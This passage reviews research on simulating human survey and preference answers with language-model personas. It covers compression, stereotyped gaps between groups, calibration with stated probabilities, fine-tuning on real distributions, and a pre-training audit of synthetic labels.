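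Interviewing 1,000 people for two hours each would cost £18,000 at the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, which is more than PRISM spent on participants. A developer with that budget could collect real preferences instead. Interviews make more sense if participants agree to let the developer reuse them for many rounds of labelling.

Using existing surveys avoids the cost of new interviews. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used the records of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either seven demographic attributes or about 175 of a person's survey answers, including the same seven attributes. The model predicted that person's answer to a question the researchers had withheld.

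The researchers measured error as the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real mix of answers. Across 15 questions, this share fell from an average of 42% with demographics to 28% with the full record. The model also distinguished individuals better. The correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28 for the chance of working full-time after 63, and from 0.31 to 0.49 for life satisfaction.

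The fuller records reduced compression but did not remove it. On the question about working after 63, real respondents' estimates of their chances clustered at the high and low ends. Given only demographics, the model placed most people in the middle. With the full record it reproduced both clusters, but still gave too few extreme answers. It also remained too good at arithmetic. Given only demographics, it answered a compound-interest question correctly nearly every time, and the full record made its mistakes only somewhat more like people's.

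Garzón and colleagues did not measure whether the records reduced exaggerated differences between groups. In their closest test, which concerned age, both versions of the model correctly predicted that older people would give themselves a lower chance of reaching a given age, but were too optimistic overall. The same data would allow a proper comparison of these differences with little extra work. However, privacy rules limit this approach, and they prevented the researchers from sending the records to a commercial model.

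### Interviews against a better question

Prolific, a participant-recruitment company, tested whether interviews improve simulated surveys. It surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics and had an AI interviewer question them in more depth. It then simulated the survey with no personal information, with demographic personas, and with demographics plus interview transcripts, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

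Simulating 996 people from their demographics produced about three times the error of asking the model for the population's distribution of answers. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, attributed this to personas converging on stereotyped, most common answers. Interview transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the result was still worse than asking for the distribution without giving the model information about anyone.

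Asking for a probability for each answer, instead of one answer per persona, was free and helped more, cutting the error by 35 to 48%. This suggests that the single-answer format caused much of the error. Probabilities may not fix the gaps between groups, though. Research Live reports errors only for the whole sample, and the gaps stayed too wide in Chen and colleagues' survey comparison.

Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in finding simulations inadequate. In its results, the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at naming the most popular answer. A developer who needs one label per pair, and scores methods only on that label, could therefore judge a method accurate even though it erases disagreement.

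Product reviews offer evidence closer to preference labels. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares personas based on real behaviour with about 268,000 Amazon users, and finds that the personas' preferences are still less diverse than the users'. This finding doesn't show whether the personas exaggerate differences between demographic groups, but theory suggests that lost diversity can harm a personalized reward model more than exaggerated differences do.

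### How much of a person the description captures

A simulation can match many of someone's answers without knowing anything about them, because people agree on a lot. For *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), Ahn, Mao and Lee separated this shared part from what is individual. They write a person's answer as the average answer to the question plus the person's deviation from it, and split the deviation further:

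$$x_{ij} = m_j + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

m_j is the average answer to question j, and a_i is person i's tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions. b_ij is the person's particular view on question j, and e_ij is noise that varies between occasions. If Carol tends to give high ratings, that is part of a_i. Her dislike of mediation by relatives is part of b_ij, which is the most important term for a personalized reward model to learn.

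The researchers measured how well models predicted the deviations in four public datasets. One of these has more than 400,000 participants, of whom they analysed 55,751. The predictions tracked between 1.8% of individual variation, in the largest dataset, and 10.8%, in a political survey, measured as the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions.

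Across 18 studies with 1,728 participants, Ahn and colleagues could compare thin and rich personas on the same model, GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person | Individual variation tracked |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
| Demographics, personality, thinking tests and economic preferences | 4.44% |

The richer persona doubled the figure, and the improvement was real, since the figure fell to 0.036% or less when the researchers assigned the predictions to the wrong participants. But the figure was still small. A simple regression that used the same records and learned from other participants' answers to each question reached 9.00%, so the records contained useful information that the language model didn't use.

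People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. In another dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation in their deviations, general tendencies for 6.4%, and stable views on particular questions for 54.8%. The language model recovered about a tenth of those stable views, while participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

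This helps explain why Garzón and colleagues got better results from survey records. They withheld only the question the model had to predict, so the record often included answers to closely related ones. Carol's remark about the pastor would help a model choose between two answers about a family quarrel, but her gardening and personality test scores probably wouldn't. Even a relevant remark may not be enough, since the models in Liu and colleagues' study sometimes reverted to the group's usual view when a persona stated an unusual one.

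Ahn and colleagues' measure, the squared correlation, can't detect exaggeration. It stays the same if a model correctly predicts who lies above and below the average but makes every deviation three times too large. A model may therefore predict which side a person is on and still place them too far from the other side, and their data contain a possible example. The model tracked individual views much better on questions about support for policies, where individual views contributed 13.4 percentage points to the variation it explained, than on other questions, where they contributed 0.4. Other studies found some of the largest exaggerations on political questions.

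## Trials of calibration and training on real distributions

Distribution calibration means adjusting simulated answers until their spread and the gaps between groups match those of real people. A developer can ask the model for probabilities and sample answers from them, train the model on real groups' answers, or rescale the simulated gaps afterwards.

### Drawing labels from stated probabilities

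Researchers can ask the model what share of people with Carol's profile would prefer each response, then draw the label at random with those odds. This prevents a 60% preference from appearing in 100% of the labels, but the labels' accuracy still depends on the model's estimate.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a model's estimate of how a group's answers are distributed. They read the model's internal probabilities for the answer letters, had it write a string of 30 answers as if sampling from the group, or had it state a percentage for each option. The questions covered American opinions, opinions in other countries, and how likely people were to read each of 235 books.

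The error is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares of each answer. If the real split is 60–40 and the simulated one is 90–10, the error is 0.3, because 30% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real split. The table gives the average error for the three models that were tested in all three ways.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Internal probabilities |
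|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The internal probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.363. Ignorance about the groups is only part of the reason. When Meister and colleagues told a model exactly how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip, its internal probabilities were still far from correct, while its stated percentages and strings of flips were much closer. The strings are also at a disadvantage, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

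Raising the temperature cut the error of GPT-4's internal probabilities to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. It also can't change which of two answers is more probable, and in Zhou and colleagues' comparison it left errors in the order of groups.

Stated percentages are therefore the best of the three. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4 had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the groups' answers. The crowd workers are a low standard, though, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing party.

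Stereotypes also remained. On average, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of saying they were very likely to read a given book, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Meister and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype of Democrats as readers, although the model could also be overestimating everyone's interest in books, which would explain some of the excess. The excess shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Personas helped less with predicting book preferences than political opinions, which is discouraging for preference labels because a choice between two responses is often a matter of taste.

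### Stated and internal answers in newer models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They measured how evenly answers were spread with normalised entropy, which averaged 0.32 for internal probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for people. With two options, those values correspond to splits of about 94–6, 72–28 and 79–21. Labels drawn from stated percentages would therefore contain slightly too much disagreement, a much smaller error than the near-unanimity of labels drawn from internal probabilities.

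The two kinds of probability also often differ on which answer is most likely. When three open models played people from various countries, this happened on 37% of World Values Survey questions, and neither kind's top answer was consistently closer to people's most common one. A developer who switches from single answers to stated percentages may therefore change which answer is most likely, as well as how likely it is.

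Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. It agreed with the model's own most likely answer 96% of the time, compared with 72% for stated percentages alone, but its average distance from people's answers was larger, at 0.338 compared with 0.288. Its entropy was 0.73, almost the human value, so a simulated group can evidently disagree about as much as people do and still divide over the wrong options. For preference labels, closeness to people matters more than consistency with the model's own behaviour, so the stated percentages look like the better choice.

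A model's stated percentages can be stable but wrong, so repeating a prompt doesn't show whether they are accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely travellers with different profiles were to choose each of 300 American airports. When they repeated a prompt, the most likely destinations settled quickly. But the top five matched across Llama models of different sizes in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did.

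### Training on real groups' answers

A developer who has real distributions can train a model to reproduce them. The training example is a question, a group and the share of the group that gave each answer. Training then minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where p_k is the real share of answer k and q_k the model's probability for it. Suppose the real split is 60–40. A prediction of 50–50 has a loss of 0.02, while a prediction of 90–10 has a loss of 0.31, because it nearly ignores an answer that 40% of people gave. The loss is zero only when the prediction matches the real split, so training no longer rewards the model for always backing the majority.

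In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used SubPOP, a dataset of American survey answers, to train four base models on 22 groups' answers to 3,229 Pew Research Center questions. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

The paper reports that training reduced the distance from people's answers by up to 46%. On the Pew questions, the reduction calculated from the published results is 32 to 40% relative to the best prompt for each model. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the distance fell from 0.153 to 0.096. The result is closer to 46% if 0.031, the distance between two samples of real people, is first subtracted as unavoidable error. Calculated that way, training removed about 47% of the avoidable error for the smallest Llama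 model.

That model improved almost as much for groups it had not seen in training. Training removed an average of 45% of its avoidable error on age groups left out of the training data, compared with 47% for the groups included. A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78% of the total improvement, so a smaller survey could still be useful.

The SubPOP trial also shows why accuracy on single answers is a poor target. A comparison method, which combines models trained on text from different communities, correctly predicted a group's most common answer more often than ordinary prompting did. But its predicted distributions were further from people's actual distributions than an even spread over all the options.

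A smaller distance doesn't prove that the model represents differences between groups better. Suppose the average answer for each of two groups is off by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real gap of 0.05 could then appear as anything from −0.15 to +0.25. Training might also improve every group's answers by teaching the model how people answer surveys in general.

Suh and colleagues checked for this by naming the wrong group in the prompt. Among real people, answers differ more the further apart two groups are in education. The trained Llama model showed a similar pattern, including for education levels it had not trained on, and the untrained one did not. The trained model's predictions therefore respond to the group named, but the check only compares patterns and doesn't establish that the differences between groups are the right size.

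The same check gave a less favourable result in a study of countries. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries. They then replaced the country in each test prompt with a randomly chosen one. Between about half and nine-tenths of the improvement from training remained, depending on the model, which means that much of what the models had learned was not specific to any country.

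Models also had more trouble with new questions than with new countries. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.88 to 0.89 for mostly unseen countries on questions from its training data. On new questions it scored about 0.78, even for countries it had trained on. Labelling preferences would usually be more like answering new questions, because the prompts and responses are new.

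Cao and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less between countries than people's did, both before and after training. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that country explained too much of the variation. If a developer further shrank the differences between countries in models like Cao's, the error would grow.

Both training studies used surveys, and neither trained models to choose between chatbot responses. Adapting the method to that task would require knowing what share of each group prefers one response over another, so many members of each group would have to judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't provide these shared judgments.

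### Rescaling a group's shift

Rescaling leaves the model as it is and multiplies the effect of a profile by a correction factor:

$$k = \frac{\text{real difference from the average}}{\text{shift caused by the profile}}$$

In Occhipinti and colleagues' rating data, the Black profile raised instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings by 0.080, while Black raters' own ratings were only 0.052 above average. Multiplying the models' shift by 0.052/0.080 = 0.65 makes it match the human difference. The table shows the factor needed for the same profile on the other tasks, and for women on offensiveness.

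| Profile and task | Real difference | Simulated shift | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 | 0.65 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 | 0.08 |
| Black, intimacy | +0.048 | +0.030 | 1.6 |
| Black, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 | 9 |

The factor of 0.65 would leave women's shift at 0.025, about eight times the real difference. It would increase the error on intimacy and politeness, where the Black profile's shift is already too small.

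Scaling can't correct a reversed difference either. Multiplying the reversed politeness gap between Black and White raters by 0.65 changes it from −0.048 to −0.031, which still has the wrong sign. A negative factor would correct the sign, but the direction would then come entirely from the human data.

Each group and task, and possibly each dataset, therefore needs its own human data. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2024) examined models' agreement with different groups on five offensiveness datasets. Only the difference between White and Black raters was consistent across all five.

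The factor is also hard to estimate precisely. If the real difference of 0.052 had a standard error of 0.02, the factor could plausibly lie between 0.16 and 1.14, so the data couldn't rule out that the original shift was about right. Even a perfect factor would correct only the shift, so the models would still underrate politeness in general. It also wouldn't fix compression, because it moves every member of a group by the same amount.

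### Matching a group without matching its members

Suppose 60% of rural women prefer the response about forgiveness in each of ten pairs about family quarrels. This could be a group in which 60 of every 100 women choose forgiveness every time and the other 40 never do. It could also be a group in which each woman has a 60% chance of choosing it on each pair, regardless of her earlier choices. Both groups split 60–40 on every pair, but a woman who rejects forgiveness once will always reject it in the first group, while in the second she still has a 60% chance of choosing it next time.

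If a developer draws each label separately from the group's probabilities, the simulated users behave like the second group. Their choices match the group's real distribution on every pair, but a persona's past choices don't help predict its next one once the group is known. A personalized reward model trained on these labels would learn to ignore a user's history and rely on the group, as if all the group's members were identical.

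One remedy is to randomly choose a leaning for each persona once and use it for all related pairs. Deciding how closely a persona's choices should agree requires data from real people who each judged several such pairs, because separate percentages for each pair don't show how consistently the same person chooses.

Even then, the developer knows only that 40% of the group prefers the other response. Finding out whether Carol is one of them takes information about Carol herself. Garzón and colleagues found a related difference when they used simulated Americans to repeat an earlier study of retirement saving. Personas built only from demographics reproduced saving's separate links to financial knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future. Only personas built from people's own survey answers also reproduced how the three factors combine, though some effects still had the wrong size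 or direction.

Calibration can also make labels look worse, because labels drawn at random match fewer individual members' choices than majority labels do. A developer who checks only individual accuracy would therefore reject the calibrated labels.

### Changes to the training data

A developer can also change which labels the reward model is trained on, most simply by adding labels from real people. A small share of real labels restores the variation among members of a group more than it shrinks an exaggerated gap between groups, but real labels can also supply the figures for calibration.

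The group-swap test changes a persona's group while holding its other details fixed. For example, the model labels the same pair of responses for a religious persona and for a secular one with the same age, town and hobbies. If it picks the family-duty response for the religious persona and the other response for the secular one on 30 of 100 pairs, and gives both personas the same label on the remaining 70, the swap has produced a gap of 30 points.

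Dropping the 30 pairs whose labels changed would reduce the gap to zero. This is right if the real gap is zero, but if it is 10 points, the reward model loses a real difference. Giving both personas the same label on every pair has the same drawback. Keeping about 8 of the 30 changed pairs would leave a gap of roughly 10 points (8 out of 78). The developer needs human data to know how much of the difference to keep.

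The persona must also stay coherent after the swap. If Carol becomes secular but still goes to church every week, the model receives a contradictory description. The human comparison should be between religious and secular people who match on the other details, because the overall gap between the two groups also reflects differences in age and region.

Training on ties, the pairs of equally good responses with a random winner, can also weaken an unwanted association. The reward model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same reward. To select ties, Moya and colleagues therefore rank them by how much the model's rewards differ, which requires only scoring the responses. For Carol's group, the most useful ties would be pairs that real members like equally but the model scores very differently.

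There is little evidence that these steps work on persona-conditioned labels. Ding and colleagues came closest to testing this, but even the "human" labels in their model-training experiments were synthetic. Moya and colleagues' hotel test shows that ties can reduce reliance on an irrelevant feature of a response, which is a different problem from giving a user's group too much weight. The figures for swapping and dropping come from worked examples, not experiments.

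### An audit before training

A developer can check a sample of labels before paying for the full set.

1. Collect real choices on the kinds of prompt the assistant will receive. Have many members of each group judge the same pairs, and have each person judge several related pairs. With 200 people per group, the gap on one evenly split pair has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.
2. Have the model state a probability for each response while playing personas that match those people. Present each pair in both orders.
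3. Compare the simulated gaps with the real ones, topic by topic, using equal numbers of real and simulated people. Two halves of the human sample show how much difference to expect by chance.
4. Draw the labels, then check whether a persona's choices on related pairs agree about as often as a real person's do. This catches both compression and labels drawn without any lasting preference.
5. Swap the group line, then replace it with an irrelevant one. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used "you are an annotator who lives in house number 5". If the house number moves the choices as much as religion does, the shift has little to do with religion.
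6. Add a detail that contradicts the stereotype, such as Carol's bad experience with a pastor as mediator, and check that the relevant labels change.
7. Correct the labels using some of the human choices and test them on the rest. Where a gap runs the wrong way, or the human sample is too small to tell, use real labels for that topic or leave the group out of the persona.
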